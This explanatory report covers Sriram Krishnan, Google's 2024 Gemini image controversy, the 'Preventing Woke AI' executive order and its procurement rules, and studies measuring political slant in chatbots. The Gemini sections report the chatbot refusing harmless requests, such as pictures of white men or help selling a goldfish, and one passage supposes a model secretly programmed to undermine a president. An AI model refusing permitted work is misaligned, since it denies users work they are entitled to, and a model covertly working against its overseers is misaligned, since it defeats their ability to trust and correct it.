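# Sriram Krishnan on political bias in AI models and the "Preventing Woke AI" order

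## What went wrong with Google's Gemini images in 2024, and how did Krishnan react?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It requires the large language models (LLMs) that United States federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. LLMs learn from large amounts of text and answer prompts in ordinary language. "Woke" refers to progressive views on race, gender and social justice, and is now mostly a hostile term. Much of the complaint behind the order goes back to February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot answered requests for pictures of German soldiers of the Second World War with images of people of color. The order cites this episode as an example. Press reports named Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, as one of the order's two architects.

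Krishnan was born and educated in India and moved to the United States in 2007 to work at Microsoft. According to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage*, he stayed about six years, mostly working on the Azure cloud service, before taking senior product jobs at Snap, Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter. The Milken Institute's short biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, credits him with helping to shape Twitter's home timeline. Around the start of 2021 he became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and in 2023 he moved to London to lead its first office abroad. Trump named him senior policy adviser on AI in December 2024. He left at the end of June 2026 and gave no reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). David Sacks, who had recruited him to the White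 House, said Krishnan would remain an "outside adviser", according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile. The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* cites three unnamed people who said he is now raising money to invest in AI companies. In Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, an interview with the lawyer John Quinn on 28 July 2026, Krishnan said he wanted to carry on the work he had begun in government but was going to be "mysterious and vague" about how.

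### How a developer shapes a chatbot's answers

The Gemini affair is hard to understand without knowing roughly how companies steer chatbots. Companies have four main ways to do it, and users can see almost none of them.

The first is the choice of training data. A model reproduces the patterns in its training text and pictures, including the skewed ones. Midjourney, an early image generator, was trained on a lot of digital art and fan art scraped from the web. Users who asked it for just a "woman" tended to get a pouting, slightly sexualized white woman, according to a *New York* magazine article quoted in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. A developer can correct the data itself by collecting better pictures. Adobe did this for its Firefly generator by paying photographers to shoot thousands of photos, but most companies would rather not spend the money.

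After a model has learned from its main data, developers fine-tune it with further training, often on human ratings, to shape how it answers. If the raters keep rewarding cautious answers, the model becomes cautious even on questions they didn't rate. Developers can find out how far this caution spreads only by testing the model.

Writing a system prompt takes less work. This is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the chatbot, which the user normally does not see. An instruction to show a mix of people, for example, applies to every conversation unless it includes exceptions.

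Finally, the chatbot can rewrite the user's request before passing it to the image model, which in Gemini's case was a separate Google model called Imagen 2. If someone types "a person walking a dog", the image model might receive "an Asian woman walking a dog". The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* describes Gemini's technique as adding words such as "African", "Asian" or "Latin" to users' requests. The user sees only the finished picture and cannot tell whether the model's training or an inserted word determined the person's race.

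OpenAI's ChatGPT was already adding gender and racial diversity to prompts for its DALL-E 3 image model, as Platformer had noticed at the time. One decent reason to do this is that a chatbot with users all over the world usually has no information about who is asking or whom they expect to see, so a range of faces makes it more likely that one of them will suit. Another is that rewriting prompts hides gaps in the training data at a tiny fraction of the cost of new photographs. The weakness is that an inserted word affects a request for a medieval king as strongly as one for a dog walker.

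### Three weeks in February

Dotson (2024) reported on 1 February 2024 that Google's Gemini chatbot, then still called Bard, could now make images. On Wednesday 21 February, users of X began posting pictures in which Gemini had drawn the Founding Fathers of the United States as people of color. Morris (2024) collected several of the posts in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. One user found that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate. Another proposed a game of trying to get Gemini to draw a white man, and said they had not yet succeeded. Elon Musk, who owns X and a competing AI company, called Gemini "woke" and "racist".

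Users soon posted more examples, including popes and Vikings of the wrong race. A request for the King of England produced a middle-aged white man and a likeness of Charles III, but also a young Black woman and a young Asian man. The worst pictures came from a request for German soldiers, which produced people of color in German uniforms of the Second World War, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by SFist (2024).

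The refusals were a separate problem, and they angered people at least as much. The technology newsletter Stratechery noted that week that Gemini seemed to turn down every request for a picture of white men. This looked like a rule about who may appear, rather than a mistake in carrying out a request, such as drawing a Viking as Black.

Google first responded on Wednesday 21 February. Its communications staff wrote that depicting a wide range of people was generally a good thing but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would keep reflecting its global user base for open-ended requests, but that historical requests had "more nuance to them" and needed further tuning. The next day, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

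Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, gave a fuller explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". This explains the Vikings and the soldiers. Raghavan attributed the refusals to a second error: the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and had begun to treat harmless requests as sensitive. He wrote that users who ask for a white veterinarian with a dog, a Black teacher in a classroom, or people in a particular historical setting should get exactly that.

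This was a fairly direct apology but an incomplete explanation. Raghavan wrote of "tuning" and never mentioned the rewriting of users' requests, which outside observers took to be the main mechanism. He did not explain why the excessive caution affected pictures of white people so heavily, when a model that was merely overcautious about race should have refused requests for every group. He also promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back, which raises the question of how much testing Google did before launching it.

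The controversy continued after the pause because people turned to Gemini's written answers. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, noted that Gemini would not help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or help sell a goldfish, and that it struggled to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality (rules on how internet providers treat traffic) had done more harm. Some critics called for Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to resign (Kahn, 2024, *What Google's 'woke' AI image controversy says about AI—and about Google*). By 28 February Pichai had told staff that the chatbot's bias was "totally unacceptable" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*).

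### Ideology or a rushed fix?

Google meant to diversify the pictures, as Krawczyk said while complaints were still coming in. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about what the failures show about the company.

Thompson changed his mind within a week. At first he accused Google of being so scared of bad press about bias that it would falsify history to avoid it. Gemini's written answers persuaded him otherwise. He reasoned that a merely frightened company would not let its chatbot voice contentious opinions, and these opinions all seemed to lean the same way. He quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who had called Gemini's outlook "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors". Thompson wanted Google to remove the employees who used its products for political ends, along with the managers who had let them, up to and including Pichai.

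Several former Google staff gave similar accounts to Block and Reingold (2024), saying in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* that the company put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the usual name for corporate programs on race and gender, ahead of good work. Solana went further in *Google's Culture of Fear*, reporting from interviews with employees that Google knew before the launch that its DEI commitments were damaging Gemini's performance. These sources had inside knowledge, but they also had a grievance or a worry and chose to talk to sympathetic outlets, so contented engineers are unlikely to be among them.

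A competing explanation is that image models had a long record of stereotyping and Google rushed out a correction that was too crude. Dave Willner, who had run trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, but that the people doing it at Google probably had neither the resources nor the time to do it properly. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni said in remarks carried by AI News (2024) that image models have no notion of time, so any diversifying technique would apply broadly to every picture the model made. That would include pictures of German soldiers in 1943, which should have been an exception. Luccioni also doubted that the problem has a clean solution, since in her view "an 'unbiased' model doesn't exist" and each company picks a stance.

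The rushed fix explains the pictures better than a political agenda does. The strongest evidence is the images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms, which a blunt rule would produce if nobody had written exceptions to it. No progressive program calls for such images, and a designer with an agenda would have excluded them first.

The refusals and written answers are harder to explain. A word inserted into an image prompt cannot affect a paragraph about fossil fuels, so something else, most likely fine-tuning, shaped those responses. Nobody at Google need have written the opinions down, because raters with similar outlooks can pass on their preferences without being told to. Some of the examples, surely including the goldfish, look more like general overcaution than politics. The evidence is also thin, since most of it consists of single screenshots and a chatbot can answer the same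 question differently from one try to the next. Silver wrote that he had reproduced one of the answers, but a few cases picked because they were striking cannot show how often Gemini's answers were politically slanted, or by how much.

Silver made a better point about the launch when he wrote that asking for Vikings or hockey players is "the base case, not an edge case", something any tester would try in the first hour. So either Google barely tested the feature, or people saw the results and released it anyway. The rushed-fix account explains how the bad pictures came about, but does much less to explain why the feature was released in that state.

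### Krishnan on the silence at Google

Krishnan's one known comment on Gemini addresses that question. It has turned up only as a quotation, not in any post, podcast or interview of his own. The quotation appears in *Finetuning the Matrix*, an undated essay by a former Google employee in The American Mind, a magazine of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. The essay identifies him as "of Andreessen Horowitz", which suggests he made the remark between the scandal in February 2024 and his departure from the firm at the end of that year.

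Krishnan said he had been part of organizations with "an implicit progressive political leaning", so he could see why it would have been hard for anyone at Google "to point out the obvious". He compared the situation to the story of the emperor's new clothes, saying that whoever points out that the emperor is naked gets thrown in prison, "or in this case, dragged before HR".

In the quotation, Krishnan explains only why nobody stopped the pictures, without accusing Google of deliberately building its politics into Gemini or saying how the pictures came about. The essay's author goes much further, blaming DEI for the product itself and urging legal attacks on corporate hiring practices. Nothing in the quotation suggests that Krishnan endorsed either position.

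Krishnan was also guessing by analogy. He had worked at Microsoft, Snap, Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter, but published accounts of his career do not mention Google. His guess was informed by experience at large technology companies, not by anything he had seen at Google. Solana's reporting, if it is right, supports him only in part. It would mean that people inside the company knew about the problem before the launch, and that those who could have delayed the release went ahead anyway. Fear of the HR department might explain why an engineer kept quiet, but it does not explain why a manager who knew about the problem would release the product. A manager might have done that to meet a deadline.

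Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the firm where Krishnan was a partner, each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political committee for the 2024 campaign, according to the Revolving Door Project. The donations suggest where the founders stood that year, but they aren't evidence of what Krishnan thought about Gemini.

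## What does the "woke AI" order require?

The order that Krishnan reportedly helped design applies to AI that the federal government buys. Companies can still sell any chatbot to everyone else. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, has five short sections. Section 1 gives Trump's reasons, section 3 sets out two principles for LLMs, and section 4 explains how agencies should turn those principles into contract terms.

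### Reasons and examples

Trump's argument in section 1 is that Americans will rely on AI to learn and to find information, and that ideology built into a model can make its answers less accurate. The section singles out DEI as "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies of this kind. For AI, it defines DEI as including:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how a model's outputs represent races or sexes
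- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

This definition is part of the statement of purpose. The formal definitions in Section 2 cover "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system", but not "ideological" or "partisan".

The order then gives three examples without naming any companies. The first is recognizably Gemini's pictures of historical figures, which the order attributes to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In the third, a model responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*,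 repeats only the first and third examples.

### The two principles

Under section 3, agency heads may buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles.

The **truth-seeking** principle requires an LLM to be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis. Its answers must put objectivity, scientific inquiry and accuracy about history first. Where the reliable evidence has gaps or points in different directions, they must make the uncertainty clear.

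**Ideological neutrality.** An LLM must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in its answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

Writing a political instruction into a chatbot clearly counts as "intentionally" encoding a judgment. A slant that a model picked up from its training text probably doesn't, but it could still violate the requirement to be neutral or the one to be truthful.

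The exception at the end covers two situations. The model may write a one-sided answer, such as a speech in favor of a tax cut, if a user asks for one. A developer may also build in its own judgment, as long as users can easily find out about it. So the second principle is partly a rule about openness, and section 4 treats it as one.

### How section 4 puts the principles into contracts

Section 4 gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance telling agencies how to carry out the order. The guidance had to account for technical limitations and leave vendors room to comply in different ways. OMB had to let vendors meet the openness requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Where practicable, it had to avoid making them disclose model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and are often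 its developer's most closely guarded asset. OMB also had to make appropriate exceptions for national security systems, which include those used for intelligence and military operations.

Once the guidance was out, every new federal contract for an LLM had to require compliance with both principles. A vendor that breaches the contract gets a "reasonable period to cure" the breach. If it fails to do so and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays the decommissioning costs. The order doesn't define these costs, but they presumably include removing the chatbot from the agency's systems and moving its data elsewhere. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts, to the extent that this is practicable and the contracts allow it.

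Section 5 contains the usual statement that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A rival company or a member of the public who thinks an agency has bought a biased chatbot therefore cannot use the order to sue.

### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to help its staff with questions about housing policy. The vendor instructs the chatbot, in a system prompt the staff never see, to describe rent control as a failed policy and leave out any study that found benefits. An employee asks what the research shows about rent control and gets a confident, one-sided answer.

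This breaches the second principle. Somebody at the company wrote the instruction, so the judgment is intentional. The employee asked a neutral question and couldn't see the instruction, so neither part of the exception applies. If the employee had asked for the strongest case against rent control, a one-sided answer would have been fine.

The simplest fix is to delete the instruction. The vendor could instead keep it and publish the system prompt, for example through a link in the chat window, which would make the judgment readily accessible to the employee. It is less clear whether the vendor could send the prompt only to the agency's contracting office. Section 4 seems to allow this, since it accepts disclosure through documents. But the exception in section 3 refers to the end user, and few employees will look in a procurement file.

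Even if disclosed, this instruction would violate the truth-seeking principle, which has no exception for disclosure. A chatbot that leaves out contrary studies misstates the research whether or not users can read the instruction. Disclosure could do more for a milder instruction, such as one to favor market solutions where the evidence is mixed. Even then, a strict reader could object that the chatbot is no longer a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, because the disclosure exception applies only to the ban on encoded judgments.

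The case is harder if there is no such instruction and the slant comes from fine-tuning by raters who happened to dislike rent control. The system prompt would then show no sign of the slant, so the agency would have to test the model's answers. Even a clear slant in those answers wouldn't prove that the developer intended it.

### Image generators

The order defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses", which means text. For other kinds of AI, it only tells OMB to list factors agencies should consider when deciding whether to apply the principles. Two of the order's three opening examples are about pictures, but an agency buying a standalone image generator could face the same problem and not be bound by the order's main rule.

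Gemini is a less clear case. An agency buying such a product would be buying an LLM along with the image model. The second principle could plausibly apply to a hidden instruction to rewrite requests. The first fits less well because it covers requests for factual information or analysis, and someone who asks for a picture of a Viking may want neither.

### What OMB asks of vendors

OMB issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies to any LLM that an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it. It exempts AI that a contractor uses only incidentally for its own administration. It also exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to them too. Agencies need not apply the requirements to free open-source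 models, but should check these models against the principles before using them. For tools that generate images or voices, agencies must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request.

The memo repeats both principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI" from the second. The order still contains the phrase, but the omission affects the wording that agencies copy into their own rules.

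Any request for bids or order for an LLM issued after 11 December 2025 must include contract terms on the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles. In every request for bids, they must ask vendors for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
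- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

This list is undemanding and doesn't include the system prompt. In the rent control example, an agency that asked only for these items might never see the hidden instruction.

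The system prompt is on a second list of items that agencies may request if the planned use calls for them. The list also covers the kinds of output that the vendor's filters block, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and any training done outside the United States. Vendors may also have to provide the results and methods of their own bias tests. The memo mentions prompt pairs as one method. A tester might ask a model to defend a Democratic policy and then a Republican one, and check whether one answer is longer, warmer or more heavily qualified. This could reveal a slant from fine-tuning that reading the system prompt would miss.

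OMB tells agencies to choose from this list based on how they will use the AI. It gives the example of a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking matters more than ideological neutrality. An agency might need more documents for a chatbot that serves the public.

Agencies should also label the relevant requirements as "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a breach. The term on decommissioning costs appears in the order but not in the memo.

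To carry this out, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (8 May 2026) requires contracting officers to insert a standard clause on the principles into contracts in which AI is a predominant function. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every level. Vendors must submit plans for testing and reducing bias. For now the department has exempted its management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run its national laboratories, because it found the policy hard to apply to research.

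### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through, so its standard terms can apply to a large part of the federal market. In March 2026, it published a first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that was harsher than the order in several ways. The draft covered every kind of AI system, including image generators. It banned partisan judgments without the order's exception for those that users prompt or can see, and it made vendors liable for decommissioning costs without first giving them time to fix a violation.

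Industry objected, and GSA released a revised draft in June. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a narrower clause that no longer mentioned DEI and did not require vendors to disclose model weights or trade secrets. The clause became stricter in one way. The March draft asked only for "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, and the June draft removed that qualifier, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* by Jenner & Block, another law firm. On 3 August, four advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked GSA to remove the principles entirely (EPIC, 2026).

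GSA came close to doing that. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on 1 October that the final clause dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the entire ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Any AI system | LLMs that process government data | LLMs that the government buys and that process its data |
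| Vendor's main duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Follow both principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers |
| Ban on building in political judgments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions DEI | Yes | No | No |
| Decommissioning costs if the government ends the contract for cause | Vendor pays, with no period to cure | Vendor pays up to a cap, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Vendor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

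The government kept the power to run automated tests on an LLM for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause leaves vague, and to suspend use of the LLM at any time. Vendors must report any change that materially increases bias in the outputs within seven days. They must also provide documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though GSA cut the list of principles itself (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

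GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a step that let it put the policy into effect before formal rulemaking, which is still to come. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts open to many agencies, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a notice from the law firm Wiley Rein.

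Under Section 4, every new LLM contract must require compliance with both principles, but GSA's final clause appears to cover only the first. The clause also caps decommissioning costs, which the order does not. An agency that buys through GSA still has to follow the order, so it may need to add its own terms.

The Pentagon has written such terms. In a memo dated 20 October, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told the military services that compliance with the order and OMB's guidance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The memo included model language for requests for bids and for contracts, which buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

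### Enforcement

No agency is known to have cancelled an LLM contract or charged a vendor for decommissioning because of the order. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking are "pretty harsh". But Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, found that the administration had not imposed any by 25 March 2026.

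Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, is the best-known test so far. A coalition that included Hickok's own organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that buying or deploying Grok violated the order. The coalition cited outputs about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that repeated Holocaust denial talking points. The government nonetheless expanded its use of Grok, including on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform available to more than three million military and civilian staff. Hickok was a party to this complaint, but readers can easily check that the government has taken no public action.

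The timing of contracts explains some of the inaction. xAI signed an 18-month agreement in September 2025, before OMB issued its guidance. For contracts signed before the guidance, OMB tells agencies to add the new terms where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend. An agency that chose to wait could leave xAI's contract unchanged until about March 2027. But the order doesn't stop an agency from dropping a chatbot sooner if it decides the chatbot isn't truthful.

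The order was still in force at the start of December 2026. It has no expiry date, although this president or a later one could revoke it. OMB's memo will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. If it lapses, agencies would still have to buy only LLMs that follow the two principles, but they would have no current instructions on which documents to request.

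## What is Krishnan's case, and does the evidence support it?

Krishnan has no known essay or speech defending the order. His case comes from a few remarks at conferences and on podcasts, most of them made while he was talking about something else. He argues that AI models should seek the truth, that their makers should be open about how they steer them, and that nobody should tilt the answers toward the left or the right. Few people would object to that aim, but it is less clear that the order pursues it evenly, or that companies were tilting their chatbots in the first place.

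### His part in the order

The claim that Krishnan helped design the order goes back to a *Wall Street Journal* report published six days before Trump signed it. In *White House Prepares Executive Order Targeting 'Woke AI'*, Ramkumar and Linskey (2025) called Sacks and Krishnan "the architects of the executive order", citing people familiar with the matter. The White House did not immediately respond to the reporters' questions. The unnamed sources had advance knowledge of the administration's plans, since they also described a companion order on AI exports that Trump signed the same day as this one. But "architects" could mean that the two men drafted the text, or that they pushed for an order and left the drafting to others.

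Summaries of a January 2026 *Financial Times* profile go further and credit Krishnan with writing the order, but secondhand summaries are weak support for such a specific claim.

Other accounts don't settle whether Krishnan was the order's main author. An NPR story from the day of the signing, Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), reported only that countering episodes like Gemini's had become a focus for both men. The Revolving Door Project, a hostile watchdog, lists three policies that Krishnan helped draft: the AI Action Plan of July 2025, a national policy framework for Congress, and an executive order against state AI laws. It had good reason to include the "woke AI" order too, so the omission counts slightly against his being the main author.

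Credit for White House documents is loosely assigned. The summary of Krishnan's interview on *Law, disrupted* describes the Action Plan as something he "largely developed", but Dean Ball, who spent four months as a policy adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was brought in to lead its drafting. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast recorded on his last day in the job, Ball said that much of the work consisted of merging comments from many agencies' Word files into one. Both men may deserve the credit, and the order could easily have had a similar history. The evidence supports fairly well the claim that Krishnan helped to shape the order, but not the claim that he wrote it.

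### What he has said

Krishnan's most direct comments came on 17 September 2025, when Dan Primack interviewed him on stage for Axios' *White House AI adviser targets market share in race with China* (2025). He said the order was about truth-seeking and transparency, and that the administration wanted neither left-wing nor right-wing ideology in the models. He advised developers, "Don't put a thumb on the scale."

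He had spoken at a *Politico* summit the day before, but Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports nothing from him there about "woke" AI. He talked about market share, saying he wanted the world to run on American chips and models instead of Chinese ones, and warned that heavy-handed rules could stifle an industry as young as the internet was in the 1990s. ThePrint's *How SRM graduate Sriram Krishnan ended up at the White House* (2026) mentions, in a passage that draws on this summit, his wish to avoid ideological bias from either side. It doesn't quote or date the remark, so it adds little to what he told Primack.

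In August 2025 he also appeared on *No Priors*, a technology podcast. The show notes, Conviction's *America's Plan to Dominate the Full AI Stack with Sriram Krishnan*, list a chapter of under two minutes called "Algorithms and Cultural Bias". They describe AI as the latest form of American cultural export and soft power. If that is a fair account of his view, he means neutrality between American political camps. Buyers in other countries might well notice that a model that carries American culture abroad is not neutral in any wider sense.

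Krishnan returned to the subject in July 2026, a few weeks after leaving office. On *Law, disrupted*, he told Quinn that the administration's plan for a national AI law rested on "four Cs": creators, communities, children and censorship. He explained the last as "how do we actually remove bias from all of our models". He did not say how Congress would do this or what would count as bias.

### Neither left nor right?

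Krishnan's account of the order as even-handed fits some parts of it much better than others. The operative rule bans partisan and ideological judgments in general. A vendor would breach it by secretly instructing its chatbot to praise either tax cuts or affirmative action. The rule mentions DEI only as an example, and OMB's guidance leaves it out.

The reasons given for the rule mostly concern left-wing bias. The order's opening section attacks DEI and no other ideology, and all three of its examples are complaints from the right. DEI is also the only example of a biasing ideology in the White House fact sheet. Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as Michigan Public reported, though he also promised "strict impartiality". The people who spoke to Ramkumar and Linskey described the order as a response to models that officials considered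 too liberal, and nobody in that account was worried about conservative chatbots.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who co-hosted the podcast with Ball, told him that the order seemed to have two authors writing for two audiences, with a sharp opening followed by much more restrained principles. Ball partly agreed ("in some ways, sure") but insisted that the internal discussions had been nuanced throughout. He also said that when rumors of the order leaked, most people expected something far broader than anything the White House had seriously considered.

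Krishnan therefore describes the order's duty on vendors accurately, but he leaves out why the administration wanted it. This matters because the order doesn't define "ideological". A contracting officer deciding whether an answer is slanted will look for guidance in the order's examples, which all concern one kind of slant. The officer could still apply the rule evenly, but with little help from the text.

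### A rule from an opponent of rules

Krishnan generally wants very little regulation of AI. He likes to quote Sacks' line that the government should "let Silicon Valley cook". He told Quinn that nobody wants a process in which a company's lawyers must apply to an agency before the company can launch a model, and that the Trump administration would never create one. He cited drug approval as a warning, along with the decades in which, by his account, the government approved no nuclear reactors.

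A rule about the political content of chatbots looks odd next to this. Ball answered, in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, that the government was acting only as a customer and wanted to "elicit transparency" about how companies handle the values in their models. He said it was not trying to police speech between a company and a private citizen, or to define "unbiased" for every setting. He gave the example of a future model programmed to undermine whoever was president, and clever enough to do it undetected. A government run by either party would have an obvious interest in knowing that before buying the model.

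This is a better argument for the order than any Krishnan is known to have made, and it reconciles the order with light regulation. Every large customer sets specifications. The order does not require companies to get permission to release a model, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract.

But Krishnan himself has explained how a rule can spread beyond the people it binds. He complains that the laws of big states such as California and New York end up governing the whole country, because companies don't want to build fifty versions of a product. The federal government could have a similar effect because it is a very big customer. Ramkumar and Linskey noted that nearly every major technology company wants its business, and that the order could make developers extremely careful about how they build their models. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations,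 told NPR that companies might instead make separate "anti-woke" versions for the government.

How far the order's effects spread probably depends on how vendors comply. Changing a system prompt for one customer costs little, so a vendor can limit that change to the government's version. Fine-tuning costs more, and a company that retrains its main model to satisfy federal buyers will pass the change on to all its customers. The comparison with California is limited, though, because a state law binds every company that does business in the state, while a vendor can turn down a federal contract and lose only that sale.

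Krishnan's remark about removing bias from "all of our models" is harder to reconcile with his other views. Taken literally, it goes well beyond procurement to cover chatbots that private companies offer to private citizens, which Ball said the White House did not want to do. It also fits poorly with his praise for Hollywood's film ratings in the same interview, when he was discussing a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body to set AI safety standards. Krishnan said the studios rated their own films because nobody wanted government officials watching every movie for sex and swearing. An official checking chatbots for ideology would be doing a similar job. It was a spoken remark, though, and he may have meant only that the national law should discourage bias in some way.

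### Do chatbots lean left?

Krishnan gave no figures for the problem he wanted to fix. Several groups have tried to measure it, and their results depend heavily on what they measured.

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and collected about 180,000 judgments of the answers from some 10,000 Americans. The respondents saw nearly all the leading models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least, which is a little surprising a year after the Gemini affair. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people judged the new answers to be less slanted.

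This is the best evidence for the premise behind the order, because Democrats also saw a slant and partisan irritation can't explain their view. But the study measures perception, so it can't distinguish a biased answer from an accurate one that people see as left-leaning. That distinction is essential because the order demands truthfulness as well as neutrality. Chinasa Okolo, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told NPR that some people regard basic scientific facts as left-leaning, and that this distorts their view of a chatbot that states them.

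OpenAI (2025) tested its own models in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another AI model graded the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, or echoing the user's angry language. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. They did well on calmly worded questions but worse on emotional ones, and strongly liberal prompts led to more bias than strongly conservative prompts did.

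OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't measure how often answers to political questions are slanted. OpenAI designed the test and supplied the grader, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells ChatGPT.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compared models from several companies using the paired method that OMB's guidance mentions. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts on 150 topics, and a Claude model graded whether both answers in a pair showed the same depth, engagement and quality of evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

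Differences of a few points among the top scores mean little, particularly when the grader comes from one of the competing companies. Llama's score is low enough to take seriously, but the percentage alone doesn't show which side got the worse essays. The method can also miss bias, because a chatbot could write equally good speeches for both parties on request and still lean left when asked a plain question about rent control.

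The studies measure different things, so they contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Westwood and colleagues asked how answers to political questions come across, and found a lean to the left in nearly the whole industry. Anthropic asked whether models serve both sides equally well on request, and found that most of them nearly do. The later, better scores therefore don't prove that the lean has faded. All three studies also cover models that their makers have since replaced.

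This evidence supports a modest version of the premise, that in 2025 Americans of both parties tended to find leading chatbots' answers somewhat left of center. The order's language about a pervasive and destructive ideology goes well beyond that.

### A lean and an intended lean

None of these tests can show why a model leans. They examine only its answers, which would look the same whether an executive ordered the slant or nobody noticed it. The difference matters because the order forbids developers to encode partisan judgments "intentionally", and because Krishnan's image of a thumb on the scale implies that someone put it there on purpose.

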